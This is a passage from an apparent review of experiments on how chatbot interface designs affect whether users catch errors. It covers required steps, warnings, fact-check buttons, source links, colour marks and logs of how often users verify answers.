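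Awareness of manipulation did not follow the same pattern. Participants could flag any message they thought was manipulative, and 80% flagged none of the ten. Afterwards, they rated how present manipulation had been on a scale from 1 to 7. The group with the dismissable warning averaged 3.12 and the group without AI Watchdog 3.51, a difference that could be due to chance. A study that only measured whether people noticed manipulation would have missed the change in their choices. People who had just typed a reply about a message may also have seen no point in flagging it, which makes their flags hard to interpret.

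The experiment was too small to show whether the required reply made the warning worse. With 30 people in each group, the nine-point gap between the two warnings has a margin of error of about ten points either way, so the required reply could have been anywhere from slightly better than the dismissable warning to about 19 points worse. The result does undermine the assumption that more effort must mean more protection. Poonsiriwong and colleagues had predicted that the required reply would work best.

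The frequency of the alerts may be part of the explanation. Judging by the detector's average error counts, people in the group that had to reply got about 13 alerts each over 28 exchanges with the chatbot. About four of those came at points where the researchers had planned no manipulation. Having to reply to the cartoon dog so often may have tired people and left them with less attention for the next suggestion. The researchers didn't measure attention or effort, so this is a guess.

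The success of the dismissable warning is consistent with the null results for "ChatGPT can make mistakes", because the dismissable warning appeared beside a particular message and named a particular problem. The experiment measured compliance only with manipulative suggestions, so it can't show whether people also became more reluctant to take good ones.

### Six ways to slow a chatbot down

Chen and Gero (2026), in *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots*, studied turn-level frictions, which are steps that apply to every exchange. Their 24 participants wrote texts of 50 to 80 words with six different frictions, with an ordinary chatbot, and with no AI. Later, they tried to reproduce their texts (recall) and to pick out one of their own sentences from four options (recognition).

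| Friction | What it imposed | Recall, compared with the ordinary chatbot | Recognition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Think Multiplier | Prompts of at least 20 words, for a reply about half as long | Better | No clear change |
| User Echo | Drafting a reply before the chatbot gave its own | No clear change | No clear change |
| Hold Reveal | Holding down four keys to see the reply | Better | No clear change |
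| Timer Lockout | Moving a slider to see the reply for 15 seconds | Better | No clear change |
| Less is More | Replies of one sentence | Better | Better |
| Elenchus | Questions from the chatbot in place of answers | Better | Better |

All six frictions increased workload, time and participants' sense that the text was their own. Five also reliably improved recall. The exception was User Echo, which is the closest of the six to answering first. With User Echo, the chatbot still gave participants finished prose they could copy after they had drafted something. Less is More and Elenchus left participants to put the text together themselves, which may be why they also remembered its exact wording.

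Chen and Gero did not test whether any friction helped people find errors, and remembering a text better does not mean having checked it better. Someone can remember writing £8.86 and still have sent the newspaper the wrong figure. The study's topics were matters of opinion, such as whether nuclear power should meet future energy needs, so there was often no single answer to check. Participants also recalled the most when they wrote without AI, so some of the gain in recall may come from writing more of the text themselves.

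### Annoyance, clicking through and lost good advice

Chen and Gero found the clearest evidence of annoyance. All six frictions raised frustration, and on average each took longer than writing the text without AI. People needed about three minutes with the ordinary chatbot and six and a half with Think Multiplier. One participant said that supplying 100 words to get 50 back was "not a good trade-off". A company that adds such a step to every answer removes much of the reason to use its chatbot.

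However, annoyance seems to depend on whether the effort goes into the task. Chen and Gero's participants complained about losing sight of a reply halfway through reading it, but some found Elenchus's questions helpful. In the writing experiment by Ghosh and colleagues, the assumptions exercise did not raise overall workload, and six of the 12 interviewees preferred it to the alternatives. But the researchers paid all these participants to stay until the end. Irritated customers can switch to a chatbot that doesn't require the step, and none of these experiments measured how many would.

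People can also complete a step without doing what the designer intended. One of Chen and Gero's participants met the 20-word minimum by adding long strings of single letters, and another pasted in text the chatbot had already written. AI Watchdog would have accepted a full stop as a reply. However, Ghosh and colleagues found that people answered the assumptions question about more steps than the one required, though those participants could earn a bonus for good feedback, which the letter-writer can't.

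Regular mandatory checkpoints may not change users' attitude to checking. In a 2026 study of CoSLR, an AI system with such checkpoints, 22 of 63 users (35%) said they would still accept summaries they had not checked. The true share among similar users could be anywhere from about 23% to 47%. The study had no comparison group, so the checkpoints may have lowered this share, or raised it by making users feel that the system had done the checking for them. The answers also describe only what users expected to do, and accepting an unchecked summary leads to a mistake only if the summary is wrong.

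The third objection, that required steps make people use good advice less, is the most serious for a chatbot that is usually right. In the meal experiment, accuracy in choosing the ingredient was 57% over all meals with the forcing designs and 56% without them. Since people did better with forcing when the AI was wrong, they must have done slightly worse when it was right. The published averages imply that accuracy on those meals fell from about 72% to 67%, but this estimate is rough and the true loss could be zero.

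If these numbers are accurate, a forcing design raises accuracy by 19 percentage points when the AI is wrong and lowers it by five when the AI is right, so it improves the overall result only if the AI is wrong more than about 21% of the time. Many chatbots are now wrong less often than that on ordinary factual questions. The spillover in biology shows a similar risk, because people asked for the AI's answers less often even though nine in ten were right. Their own accuracy didn't fall, though, perhaps because they mainly skipped the AI on questions they could already answer.

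### Keeping the step for risky answers

The usual reply to all three objections is to require the step only for risky answers, an approach called calibrated friction. Buçinca and colleagues recommend using the most effective forcing steps on only a small fraction of decisions, selected according to how uncertain the AI is and how inclined the user is to think hard.

Their numbers, applied to the earlier example of a flag that marks 160 of a chatbot's 1,000 answers, show how much this could matter. The calculation assumes that a 30-second wait would have the same effects as the forcing designs in the meal experiment.

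| Illustrative case | Share of these answers that are wrong | Change in accuracy on these answers | Total waiting time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait before every answer | 10% | Falls by 2.6 points | More than 8 hours |
| Wait before flagged answers only | 44% | Rises by about 5.5 points | 80 minutes |

The same wait helps in the right places but lowers accuracy when used everywhere. A designer might still accept that loss if accepting wrong answers did far more damage than rejecting right ones.

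Selective steps best address the objection about annoyance, because they interrupt people less often. They do less to prevent clicking through, since a user can type a row of letters into a box whether it appears rarely or often. They also protect good advice only if users understand that a step applies to a particular answer and not to the chatbot as a whole. In Collins and colleagues' experiment, people apparently took the friction as a sign about the whole chatbot. An earlier worry was that unflagged answers would look safer than they are, but here people used the chatbot less even on the topic without friction.

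Selective steps also need a good trigger. AI Watchdog was selective, but its users still saw an alert in almost half of their exchanges. None of these experiments compared requiring a step on every answer with requiring it only on risky answers, so the advantage of selective steps has been calculated but not yet tested directly.

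## Experiments on optional checks, source links and marked passages

A designer who doesn't want to lock the copy button can offer an optional check instead. Whether it protects the letter-writer depends on what she finds if she uses it, and on how its presence affects her trust in the answer if she doesn't.

### Buttons, links, panels and colours

These features leave the user different amounts of work.

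| Feature | What the letter-writer sees | What she still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Button that runs a check | "Check this", which brings up a verdict on the answer | Press it and decide whether to believe the verdict |
| Source link | A link to the page that the chatbot cites | Open the page, find the rate and compare it with hers |
| Supporting evidence on request | A fold-out panel with a passage from the source, or with an explanation of the answer | Open the panel and judge whether it supports £8.86 |
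| Colour mark | £8.86 in orange, because the system has some reason to doubt it | Notice the colour and look the figure up elsewhere |

A verdict saves the user the most work, but the user has to trust whatever produced it. An official page is better evidence but takes more effort to use. A colour mark is technically a passive warning, but it belongs with the optional checks because it shows people where a check is most likely to be useful.

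### Political headlines with a ChatGPT fact-check

The most detailed evidence on a button that returns a verdict comes from *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2024), which used an old model. The researchers showed 2,159 Americans 40 real headlines about US politics, half of them true and half false. About half of the participants said whether they believed each headline, and the others said whether they would share it on social media.

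In January 2023, the researchers had asked ChatGPT, which then ran on a version of GPT-3.5, whether each headline was likely to be true. One group of participants saw its reply under every headline. Another group could press a button to see the same reply, and a control group saw only the headlines. DeVerna and colleagues call the first group "forced", but participants in it didn't have to read the reply, so this design wasn't a required check.

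ChatGPT recognised most of the false headlines but was little help with the true ones.

| | ChatGPT: "true" | ChatGPT: unsure | ChatGPT: "false" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 true headlines | 3 | 13 | 4 |
| 20 false headlines | 0 | 2 | 18 |

A fourth group saw fact-checks written by people. The next table shows the difference in discernment between each group and the control group, in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals.

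| What came with the headlines | Discernment in belief | Discernment in sharing |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT's reply under every headline | −4.5 (−10.0 to 0.9) | −0.4 (−3.9 to 3.1) |
| ChatGPT's reply behind a button | −0.3 (−5.5 to 5.0) | −0.7 (−4.2 to 2.9) |
| Human fact-check under every headline | +18.1 (12.0 to 24.0) | +9.0 (4.9 to 13.3) |

The first two rows compare randomised groups. Neither way of showing ChatGPT's replies made people detectably better at telling true headlines from false ones, and the intervals rule out any large improvement.

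The third row is weaker evidence because the researchers added the human fact-checks at reviewers' request and recruited that group in 2024, a year after the control group. The later participants may have differed from the earlier ones, or may have heard more about the stories. That alone probably can't explain a gain of 18 points. But the gain doesn't show that people prefer fact-checks by humans, because the human fact-checks gave a clear verdict on all 40 headlines and commented on the publisher's reputation. Nearly all of their benefit came from greater belief in true headlines, and ChatGPT had confirmed only three of those.

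ChatGPT was right about 18 of the 20 false headlines, but people who saw those 18 verdicts were not significantly less likely to believe the headlines. This result is harder to explain. The human fact-checks hardly reduced belief in false headlines either. Perhaps participants had already made up their minds about these stories, or didn't read the text under the headlines.

In the groups with a recorded rate, between 50% and 67% of participants failed an attention check, and the researchers excluded them. The remaining participants probably read more carefully than someone scrolling through a news feed.

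### When the fact-checker was wrong or unsure

Some increases and decreases don't show up in the average, so DeVerna and colleagues compared the group that saw every reply with the control group for each kind of verdict.

Belief in the four true headlines that ChatGPT had labeled false fell by 12.8 percentage points. Belief in the two false headlines for which its answer was uncertain rose by 9.1 points, and willingness to share them rose by 9.8. The only clear benefit was an 11.1-point rise in willingness to share the three true headlines that it had labeled true.

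The researchers chose at random who saw the replies, so the replies must have caused any of these changes that were not due to chance. But the researchers had not planned this analysis in advance, and each result rests on two to four headlines, so other headlines might have produced different effects. Averaged over all the headlines, the two harmful effects on belief account for about 3.5 points of the 4.5-point drop in discernment in that group.

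Of the 15 headlines that got an "unsure" reply, 13 were true. The false headlines were older, so ChatGPT was more likely to have information about them, and it often had none about the recent events in the true ones. Participants had no way of knowing that an "unsure" reply usually meant a headline was true. After seeing that reply, they believed the two false headlines more, while their belief in the 13 true ones hardly changed.

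Requiring a definite verdict from the model would not have helped much. When the researchers later told GPT-3.5 to answer only "true" or "false", it labeled 13 of the 20 true headlines false. Users can at least see that the check has failed when the verdict is unsure, but a confident wrong verdict gives them a reason to reject accurate news.

### The people who pressed the button

Participants with the button opened fact-checks for slightly more than half of the 40 headlines, averaging 21.6 in the belief group and 23.8 in the sharing group. Few people were close to these averages, since about half opened nearly every fact-check (36.7 on average) and the rest opened far fewer (7.5 on average).

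They opened about as many fact-checks for true headlines as for false ones, which suggests that pressing the button was more a habit than a response to doubt about a particular headline. But in the German experiment on election answers, people were more likely to choose to verify an answer they doubted. Designers may not be able to rely on users to save their checks for suspicious cases, at least when a check takes one click and nothing depends on the result.

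People who opened the fact-checks were also more likely to believe false headlines. For the 18 false headlines that ChatGPT had correctly identified as false, belief was 29 points higher when participants opened the fact-check than when they didn't. Willingness to share was 29 to 39 points higher for every combination of headline and verdict. Participants chose whether to look, and DeVerna and colleagues warn that these figures do not show cause and effect.

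The randomised groups show how misleading they would be. Participants opened 54% of the fact-checks in the belief group. If opening one raised belief in a false headline by 29 points, belief across the whole group with the button should have been about 16 points higher than in the control group. The actual difference was half a point, with a margin of error of about six points. Both figures could be right only if the button lowered belief by more than 30 points when participants didn't press it, which is hard to imagine.

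Nearly all of the 29-point gap must therefore come from differences between the people, or between the headlines they chose to look up. The people who clicked were more believing here, unlike the sceptical clickers in the earlier invented example of self-selection. DeVerna and colleagues suggest that some participants wanted to confirm what they already thought, or to see whether the AI was wrong. Participants who pressed the button often may also have been more inclined to say yes to everything.

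### Later evidence on faulty checks

In PsyPost's *ChatGPT fact checks can reduce trust in accurate headlines, study finds*, DeVerna said the experiment used a "now outdated" version of ChatGPT and gave participants only a single response. A current chatbot that can search the web would probably confirm far more of the true headlines, so these effect sizes don't carry over to such a chatbot. The finding that people may follow a check's mistakes depends less on the model's age.

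In a more recent experiment, *From TikTok to Telegram*, Hartwig, Biselli and colleagues (2026) showed 1,004 people simulated TikTok videos, Telegram voice messages and posts on X. They tested five ways of countering misinformation: advance lessons about manipulation, prompts to think about accuracy, notes from other users, professional fact-checks and credibility indicators. Some participants got flawless versions, while others got versions with mistakes of the kind real systems make, such as a warning on an accurate post or no warning on a false one.

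When the fact-checks and indicators were flawless, people rated misinformation as significantly less accurate. Notes from other users had a weaker effect. When the interventions contained errors, none of them significantly changed the ratings. Even the flawless ones did not significantly reduce people's willingness to share misinformation.

Some of that loss is unavoidable, because people can't respond to a warning they don't see. It would be more worrying if a few mistakes also led people to ignore correct warnings, but the loss of the average effect doesn't establish that. Participants judged other people's posts rather than a chatbot's answers. A chatbot that checks its own answer may repeat the error, as ChatGPT did when a lawyer asked it about court decisions it had made up.

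### Source links: more trust, but sometimes fewer mistakes

A source link lets users see the evidence, but it can also make people who never open it trust the answer more. *Human Trust in AI Search* tested this in 2024 with 4,927 people chosen to represent American adults. They read answers from Google's AI Overviews to questions such as how often adults need vaccines and whether gun control reduces crime. Then they rated the answers for accuracy, believability and similar qualities, and said whether they would share them with a friend.

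Participants randomly assigned to see references with the answers trusted the answers significantly more and were more willing to share them. The researchers had replaced some references with invented, broken or otherwise invalid ones, and these raised trust as much as the valid ones did. The increase was larger among people with less education.

The experiment varied the quality of the references but not whether the answers were correct. It shows that a bad link can make an answer more persuasive. To test whether links make people worse at telling right answers from wrong ones, researchers would also need to vary whether the answers are correct.

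In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Vaughan and colleagues first watched 16 people use ChatGPT to answer factual and mathematical questions, such as whether Paris has hosted the Summer Olympics more often than Tokyo. The participants looked for sources to verify details, and were less likely to accept a wrong answer when the sources contained useful information.

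In the main experiment, 308 people answered difficult questions with help from an invented chatbot called Theta. The researchers varied whether Theta was right, whether it gave an explanation and whether it gave clickable sources. Each participant saw a mixture of these types of answer.

Explanations made people rely more on Theta whether it was right or wrong. Sources increased reliance on correct answers less than explanations did, but they reduced reliance on wrong ones. This means people used the links, or at least the information about where they led, to tell good answers from bad.

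Sources nevertheless raised people's confidence in their own answers, improved their ratings of Theta's justifications and made them less likely to ask a follow-up question. If Kim and colleagues had collected only those measures, sources would have seemed merely to reassure people, much as they do in *Human Trust in AI Search*. This helps reconcile the two experiments, since people can think more highly of an answer with links and still use the links to catch more errors.

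Differences in the tasks probably matter too. Theta's users had to answer a question correctly, which gave them a reason to open a link, and the links came from real AI products. Participants in the search experiment only had to rate what they read.

Kim and colleagues also found that people relied less on wrong answers when Theta's explanation contradicted itself. For example, an explanation might give the weekly rate as £8.86 and then say it had risen to £9.95. The contradictions arose naturally and were not added at random, so answers containing them may have differed from the rest in other ways. Still, the result suggests that software could help readers without an outside source by highlighting statements that can't both be true.

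### Passages, explanations and whole documents

If users open a panel of supporting evidence, its content makes a large difference. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) asked people to check facts that an AI system had extracted from three news articles about threatened animals. The facts ranged from the location of a study to its main finding. The researchers had replaced an average of 30% of the facts with plausible errors, such as "Alberta, Canada" for a study in Scotland.

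One group checked the extracted facts against the full article. Another saw the three paragraphs whose wording best matched each fact, and a third saw an explanation written by a language model. Both shorter forms saved time, and people remained confident in their judgments. People who saw the retrieved paragraphs judged the facts about as accurately as those who had the full article. Those who saw the explanations accepted more of the AI's answers and detected fewer errors.

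However, the explanations were biased because the researchers told the model to justify every answer, including the wrong ones. It sometimes pointed out the error instead, and the researchers kept those replies. The experiment therefore shows the danger of asking an AI to defend an answer, but it doesn't show whether asking for a neutral assessment carries the same danger. By default, many chatbots also attach explanations that usually argue for their answers.

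Kim and colleagues note that an earlier study, *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* by Si, Goyal and colleagues, had already linked explanations to overreliance. In that study, 80 online workers checked claims with the help of search results or a language model's explanations. An explanation can repeat the mistake it is meant to expose, whereas a paragraph from the source gives the user independent text to compare with the answer.

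Paragraphs can also leave out important information. Irons and colleagues cite earlier work in which people who checked against retrieved passages worked faster but missed more key information. In their own experiment, they found signs that overreliance was worse for complex answers, and they suggest sending users to the full document for those. A single sentence from the official page would be enough for the letter-writer's simple question, but someone who wants to know whether she qualifies for the payment may need to read the whole page.

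These participants' only task was to decide whether each fact was correct, and the evidence was already in front of them. The results can help a designer choose what to put in the panel, but they can't show how many people would open it.

### Colour marks on doubtful passages

*Nudge Users to Catch Generative AI Errors*, published in MIT Sloan Management Review, describes an early field experiment that tested marked passages in a real work task. Researchers gave business research professionals at the consulting firm Accenture text written by ChatGPT. The professionals had 70 hours to turn it into two summaries of company profiles and could use any other sources.

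Orange marks showed statements that might be untrue, and blue text listed things the prompt had mentioned but ChatGPT had left out. One group also saw purple marks on passages that matched the prompt and reliable sources. Another group saw no marks.

| Group | Omissions caught | Time taken, compared with no marks |
|---|---|---|
| No marks | 17% | |
| Marks on likely errors and omissions | 54% | No significant difference |
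| Marks on likely errors, omissions and correct passages | 48% | 43% longer on the first task, 61% longer on the second |

The group without marks also missed more errors than the other two, 31% more on the first task and 10% more on the second. Marks on doubtful passages therefore helped and added little time. Adding marks to correct passages slowed the work without any visible gain, perhaps because people had more colours to interpret.

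Participants' stated trust in language models and their willingness to use them did not change significantly. The three groups were about equally likely to say they had become more aware of the errors to look for. The marks helped people correct the text they were given but apparently did not teach them to find errors on their own.

The marks were better than many real ones would be, because both people and algorithms helped place them. The researchers also planted some errors without marks, which could have shown whether people became less careful with unmarked text. MIT Sloan Management Review gives no separate result for these errors, so people may have caught fewer of the mistakes that a detector misses, even though they improved overall. The final summaries were 60% to 80% identical to ChatGPT's text, so an error that nobody noticed had a good chance of staying in.

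In *Human Trust in AI Search*, one group of participants saw some answers with only orange marks, on text in which the model supposedly had low confidence, and other answers with both orange marks and green ones for high confidence. Both designs lowered trust and willingness to share. Green always appeared alongside orange, so the experiment can't show whether green alone would reassure people, as designers would expect.

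The researchers kept these marks independent of the information they were testing, so their result shows how colour affects trust, whereas the Accenture experiment tested whether useful marks help people find errors. A designer could reasonably accept a small fall in trust to help users find errors. But if marks lower trust in a whole answer, users may also reject its correct parts.

Another option is to ask questions without giving a verdict. KAIST Wonder Lab's *LLM-box vs Thinking-box* (2026) describes a tool that attaches questions based on common patterns of AI error to individual sentences. In a study with 16 people, it significantly improved their ability to filter out false claims, but it took more time and mental effort than automated verdicts. Because the tool gives no verdict, users can't copy a wrong one, though they may ignore its questions. The lab also claims that the tool builds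 lasting habits of checking, but showing this would need a much longer study than a comparison of two interfaces.

### Does an unused check reassure people?

In theory, a button or link could reassure people just by being there, even if they never use it. The evidence for this effect varies in quality, and only experiments that randomly add or change the feature can test it.

| Study | What differed between the conditions | What happened | Bearing on reassurance |
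|---|---|---|---|
| *Human Trust in AI Search* | References present or absent, valid or invalid (random) | Valid and invalid references raised trust equally | Tests it, and supports it for trust |
| Knor and colleagues | Sources cited in election answers (random) | People chose to verify less when the sources were highly credible | Tests whether sources discourage checking, and supports it |
| Kim and colleagues | Clickable sources present or absent (random) | Confidence rose, but reliance on wrong answers fell | Tests the net effect, and finds protection |
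| DeVerna and colleagues | Fact-check button present or absent (random) | Belief in false headlines hardly differed | Tests the net effect, and finds no sign of reassurance |
| Yoon and colleagues | A new AI tool or an existing one | Stated trust was higher with the new tool | Only suggests it |

Links probably raise trust mostly because people see them, rather than because people open them and find good evidence. The strongest support comes from *Human Trust in AI Search*, in which valid references raised trust no more than broken or invented ones. Only people who tried to use the links could notice the difference, so if checking had caused most of the increase, valid references should have done better. Cho and Lim cite an experiment in which random citations also raised trust, which supports the same conclusion.

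Knor and colleagues' result is a useful addition because it concerns behaviour, but checking less can be reasonable when the source is good.

*UXer-AI Collaboration Process for Enhancing Trust* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2025) offers much weaker evidence. Twenty design professionals tried a prototype with a function that showed the sources of its output, and they trusted it more than an existing AI tool. The prototype also differed from that tool in other ways. The professionals valued the sources because they wanted to verify the output, so their greater trust may have come from using the function.

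The survey of older adults in China provides some evidence on the other side. Participants saw source tags that they could not open, and perceived trustworthiness fell slightly. However, the tags came with a warning, which may have cancelled out any reassurance. Liao and Sundar's cue condition might be a good test of an unused button, but this is unclear because the descriptions of what participants saw conflict.

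DeVerna and colleagues' experiment is the best test of an optional fact-check button, although its null result is imprecise. Participants left almost half of the fact-checks closed. The margin for all false headlines together was six points, so the experiment could have missed an effect of up to about 13 points on the headlines whose fact-checks stayed closed. The button also checked other people's headlines. A button that checks the chatbot's own answer might reassure users more, because it reflects on the company that offers both the button and the chatbot.

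Links therefore seem able to reassure people just by being there, but it is unclear whether buttons do the same. An optional check's overall effect on belief in wrong answers depends on how many people use it. In the earlier example, pressing a button lowered belief in a wrong answer by 20 percentage points, and seeing it without pressing raised belief by three. With those figures, the button has no net effect when 13% of users press it (3 ÷ 23). If fewer press it, more people would believe the wrong answer than if there were no button. If seeing the button without pressing it raised belief by ten points, the threshold would be a third of users.

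## Logs, eye-tracking and surveys: how often people check

If a check can reassure people who don't use it, designers need to know how many people will use it. Uptake was around half in the experiments by Liao and Sundar and by DeVerna and colleagues, but those checks took one click and participants had no task of their own to return to. Studies that record how people use source links, search engines and the chat itself report very different rates, partly because they measure different things.

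### Clicks on references

In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, Ouyang and Narechania (2026) had 12 undergraduates use nine AI systems, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek. The students judged the accuracy of answers to questions such as why leaves change colour in autumn. The researchers didn't mention the references to the students, but recorded how often they clicked one or hovered over it, which brings up a preview in most of the systems. ChatGPT had the highest rates, at about 22% for hovering and 12% for clicking.

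The description of the method doesn't define what these percentages are shares of, and the two obvious readings imply very different amounts of checking. In a separate analysis of 30 questions, ChatGPT gave an average of 9.5 references per answer. If the students clicked 12% of the references, they opened about one per answer, which is a reasonable amount of checking. If they clicked at least one reference in 12% of the answers, they opened none in the other 88%. The study also had only 12 students, too few to rank the nine systems reliably.

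The students had to judge accuracy, which should have encouraged them to check. Most systems nevertheless averaged above 4 out of 5 for satisfaction. Satisfaction was high even for Qwen, whose references scored lowest for accuracy among the nine systems, at 2.27 out of 4. Ouyang and Narechania see a possible "trust gap", in which people accept answers without validating them. But they scored the quality of the references, not the answers, and a student who accepts a correct explanation of autumn leaves without opening a link has not been misled.

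### Looking without clicking

Someone who doesn't click a source may still have read its name and decided it looked respectable. Cho and Lim used eye-tracking to record this kind of attention. Their 23 participants, all university students in their twenties, spent one minute reading each of four simulated chatbot answers about older Koreans and digital technology. Each answer displayed its sources differently. The students had to imagine they were choosing a topic for a class presentation and pick the one whose answer had the most solid evidence.

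| Layout | Where the sources appeared | Average time before the first look at a source |
|---|---|---|
| Cards | In a row above the answer | 1.0 seconds |
| Chips | In small labels at the ends of sentences | 7.3 seconds |
| Side panel | In a column to the right of the answer | 11.2 seconds |
| Bare links | As web addresses under each part of the answer | 15.7 seconds |

Every student looked at a source at least once on every screen, so people can see links they never click. However, these students had a reason to look for evidence and a minute to find it. The letter-writer could find £8.86, copy it and leave in five seconds, which is less time than the average student took to first look at a chip.

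The cards were at the top, which gave them an advantage. In eight of the 23 trials with cards, the student's eyes were already on a source when the screen appeared. Only three of the six differences between pairs of layouts were statistically significant, so the full order is less certain than it looks from the averages. Each layout also had a different topic, which may have affected how people read it.

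More time spent looking at sources doesn't necessarily mean better checking. The students spent about half as long on the chips as on the cards or the panel, but they named the chips most often as the best format. Cho and Lim think some of the extra time on the cards and panel went into working out which source belonged to which sentence, which readers don't have to do when a chip sits at the end of the sentence. The layouts made no detectable difference to how trustworthy the students found the screens, and the study didn't test how many students would have opened a source.

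### Checks made in another tab

A user can also check an answer without using the chatbot's references. Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, recorded such checks with a browser extension that logged the pages people visited. Their 199 participants answered six difficult multiple-choice questions, such as which South American country has the most plant species after Brazil. Each question came with a chatbot's answer, which was wrong half the time. Participants could open a Google search with a button below the chatbot or use any other source. They earned 10p for each question they answered correctly.

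The figures in the table are averages over the six questions. The rows overlap because people could use several sources for the same question.

| What participants did before answering | Share of questions |
|---|---|
| Visited any page outside the chatbot | 62% |
| Visited an ordinary website | 55% |
| Visited another AI source, such as a chatbot or an AI search summary | 22% |
| Wrote to the chatbot | 22% |
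| None of these | 28% |

Links that the chatbot had provided made up only 1% of the ordinary web pages that participants visited. Nearly everyone who checked did so by searching, so counting only clicks on references would have missed almost all of them. The search button made searching unusually easy, but most people with a browser can open a search engine almost as quickly.

A chat log would not have shown most of the checking either. The published figures imply that for about half of all questions, participants visited other pages and wrote nothing to the chatbot, so in the log they would look the same as people who accepted the answer without checking it.

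People probably check less than this in everyday life. These participants could earn a small reward for being right, knew that the extension was recording them, and had a search button in front of them. Most people who started the survey left when they learned they had to install the extension, and those who stayed may have been more willing to make an effort. Yazan and colleagues also excluded anyone who had copied all six of the chatbot's answers and finished in under five minutes. This is a sensible way to remove careless survey-takers, but some people use chatbots just as carelessly in everyday life.

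### Who checks, and when

Participants tended to check either everything or nothing. Ordinary websites were visited by 82 participants for all six questions, by 54 for only some, and by 63 for none. Yazan and colleagues conclude that the decision to check depends mainly on the user, not the answer.

Trust in chatbots was the strongest predictor among the characteristics they measured. People who trusted chatbots more were less likely to visit other websites or other AI sources, and more likely to ask the same chatbot further questions. This fits the cost model. One participant wrote, "I use chatgpt through my day, so I kind of blindly trust it".

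Yazan and colleagues treat this as people's trust before the experiment, but they measured it afterwards. By then, people who checked the answers had had a good chance to discover that the chatbot was often wrong. Another participant explained their distrust by saying that chatbots were "mostly wrong", which may well have been based on the previous twenty minutes of the experiment. Low trust may therefore have been a result of checking as well as a cause of it.

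Participants were no more likely to visit a website when the chatbot was wrong than when it was right. They had few cues for telling the two apart, because the researchers chose the most common misleading answer in search results for each question and edited it to resemble the correct answer in structure. Only the 54 people who visited a website for some answers but not others could have shown an effect of the answer's accuracy, so the experiment might have missed a moderate effect.

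Doubt still seems to matter, as it did in Knor and colleagues' election experiment. Yazan and colleagues' participants searched the web more often for questions they considered hard for a chatbot, although they gave this opinion after answering. This is difficult for designers because people can also doubt correct answers. Participants who thought a question was hard for the chatbot were more likely to reject its answer, whether it was right or wrong.

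People who were more familiar with AI terms such as "hallucination" and "large language model" didn't check significantly more often, but they were more likely to reach the right answer when the chatbot was wrong. Perhaps they were better at judging what they found when they checked.

Half the participants had a warm version of the chatbot, which used emojis and opened with "Amazing question!". They checked about as often as the others, but their odds of agreeing with a wrong answer were roughly twice as high. This fits Liao and Sundar's finding that a friendly manner raises trust in false information. However, the warm version didn't significantly reduce the number of questions people got right, which weakens this evidence.

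### Whether the checking helped

Participants depended heavily on the chatbot even with the whole web available. Their odds of choosing the correct answer were almost eight times as high when the chatbot was right as when it was wrong. Participants who visited a larger number of ordinary websites did no better, but those who visited more AI sources did. Yazan and colleagues suggest that checking with another AI tool can be an alternative to a web search.

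Web search probably failed largely because the researchers picked questions on which sources conflict. For the question about plants, the correct answer was Colombia and the chatbot's wrong answer was Venezuela, but a Wikipedia page ranked Venezuela higher, so participants could easily find a page that agreed with the chatbot. Yazan and colleagues think that many participants looked for such a page because they had seen the chatbot's answer first, and took one matching source as enough. The letter-writer's check would be easier, since a government page settles the rate.

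The case for consulting more AI sources is weaker than the headline result suggests. Yazan and colleagues found that participants who used more AI sources were more accurate than other participants, but that the same participant was no more accurate on the questions where she used more of them. If the additional sources had supplied the right answers, she should have done better on those questions. The participants who turned to several AI tools may simply have been better at this kind of task.

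The association was also statistically significant only when the original chatbot was right, when a check is least needed. When it was wrong, the estimate was small and could easily have been due to chance. Several chatbots gave the same outdated figure of £8.86, so the letter-writer might have asked two of them and become more confident in the wrong answer.

### Doubt expressed in the conversation

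Researchers have much more data on what people write to chatbots than on what they do in other tabs. In *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, Biswas and Lin (2026) analysed 489,283 chatbot answers together with the user's next message. The conversations came from two public collections, one of chats people had shared online and one of chats users had agreed to release for research. An AI model classified the users' replies. Of the 368,644 replies to a checkable claim or recommendation, 28.7% questioned the answer.

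That figure combines two kinds of reply. In *checking*, the user asks for evidence or confirmation, as in "What is your source?" or "Are you sure?" In *challenging*, the user says the answer is wrong or offers a different one. Biswas and Lin counted every other reply that continued from the answer as accepting it.

The rate is much higher than the click rates, but it includes some very weak checks, such as writing "Are you sure?", which asks the system that made the claim, as the lawyer in *Mata v. Avianca* did. The rate also leaves out checks made outside the chat. If the letter-writer looks up the official rate, corrects her letter and never returns to the chat, her check isn't in the data, because Biswas and Lin included only answers that got a reply. If she finds that the figure is right and asks the chatbot about something else, she counts as accepting it. She would count as challenging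 it only if she came back and told the chatbot about the £9.95.

The measured rate could also be too high or too low for other reasons. People may be especially likely to share conversations in which a chatbot made an odd mistake, and the rate was higher in the shared collection (30.3%) than in the other (25.2%). One person reviewed a sample of the AI model's labels and agreed with 89% of the checking labels and 92% of the challenging labels. Nobody estimated how many such replies the model had missed.

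Questioning was concentrated in certain conversations. In the top tenth of conversations with at least five relevant replies, users questioned more than 70% of the answers. Such conversations were more common in technical help (14%) and information-seeking (12%) than in writing tasks (5%). This may be partly because users whose code fails to run learn of the error without looking for it.

Still, differences between conversations accounted for only about a fifth of the variation, so users often questioned one answer and accepted the next. Participants in the study by Yazan and colleagues were more likely to check everything or nothing. This may be partly because they answered six hard questions in a row for the same reward, while real conversations mix easy and hard ones.

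Biswas and Lin also looked at warnings inside the answers. Users were about 1.5 times as likely to check an answer, rather than accept it, if it contained a disclaimer, and 1.7 times as likely to challenge it. When the chatbot suggested checking, both ratios were about 1.2. These results may not contradict the null results for "ChatGPT can make mistakes". A chatbot may add a disclaimer when a question is difficult or risky, and users may question those answers anyway. The disclaimers also appeared in only some answers, so users had more reason to notice them than a fixed line of small type.

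A low rate of clicking can partly reflect a lack of links, because users often had none to click. Almost 32% of the answers in the analysis appealed to research, experts or some other authority, but only 1.3% contained a web address. The true gap is probably smaller, because the software that detected these appeals was right only about two thirds of the time, and the saved conversations had lost some links that users saw on the screen.

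### What people say about their checking

Yazan and colleagues' experiment allows a direct comparison of what people said and what they did. After the six questions, the researchers asked participants how they had decided whether to trust the chatbot, and sorted the replies by what participants wrote about fact-checking.

| | Always checked | Sometimes checked | Never checked, or didn't mention it |
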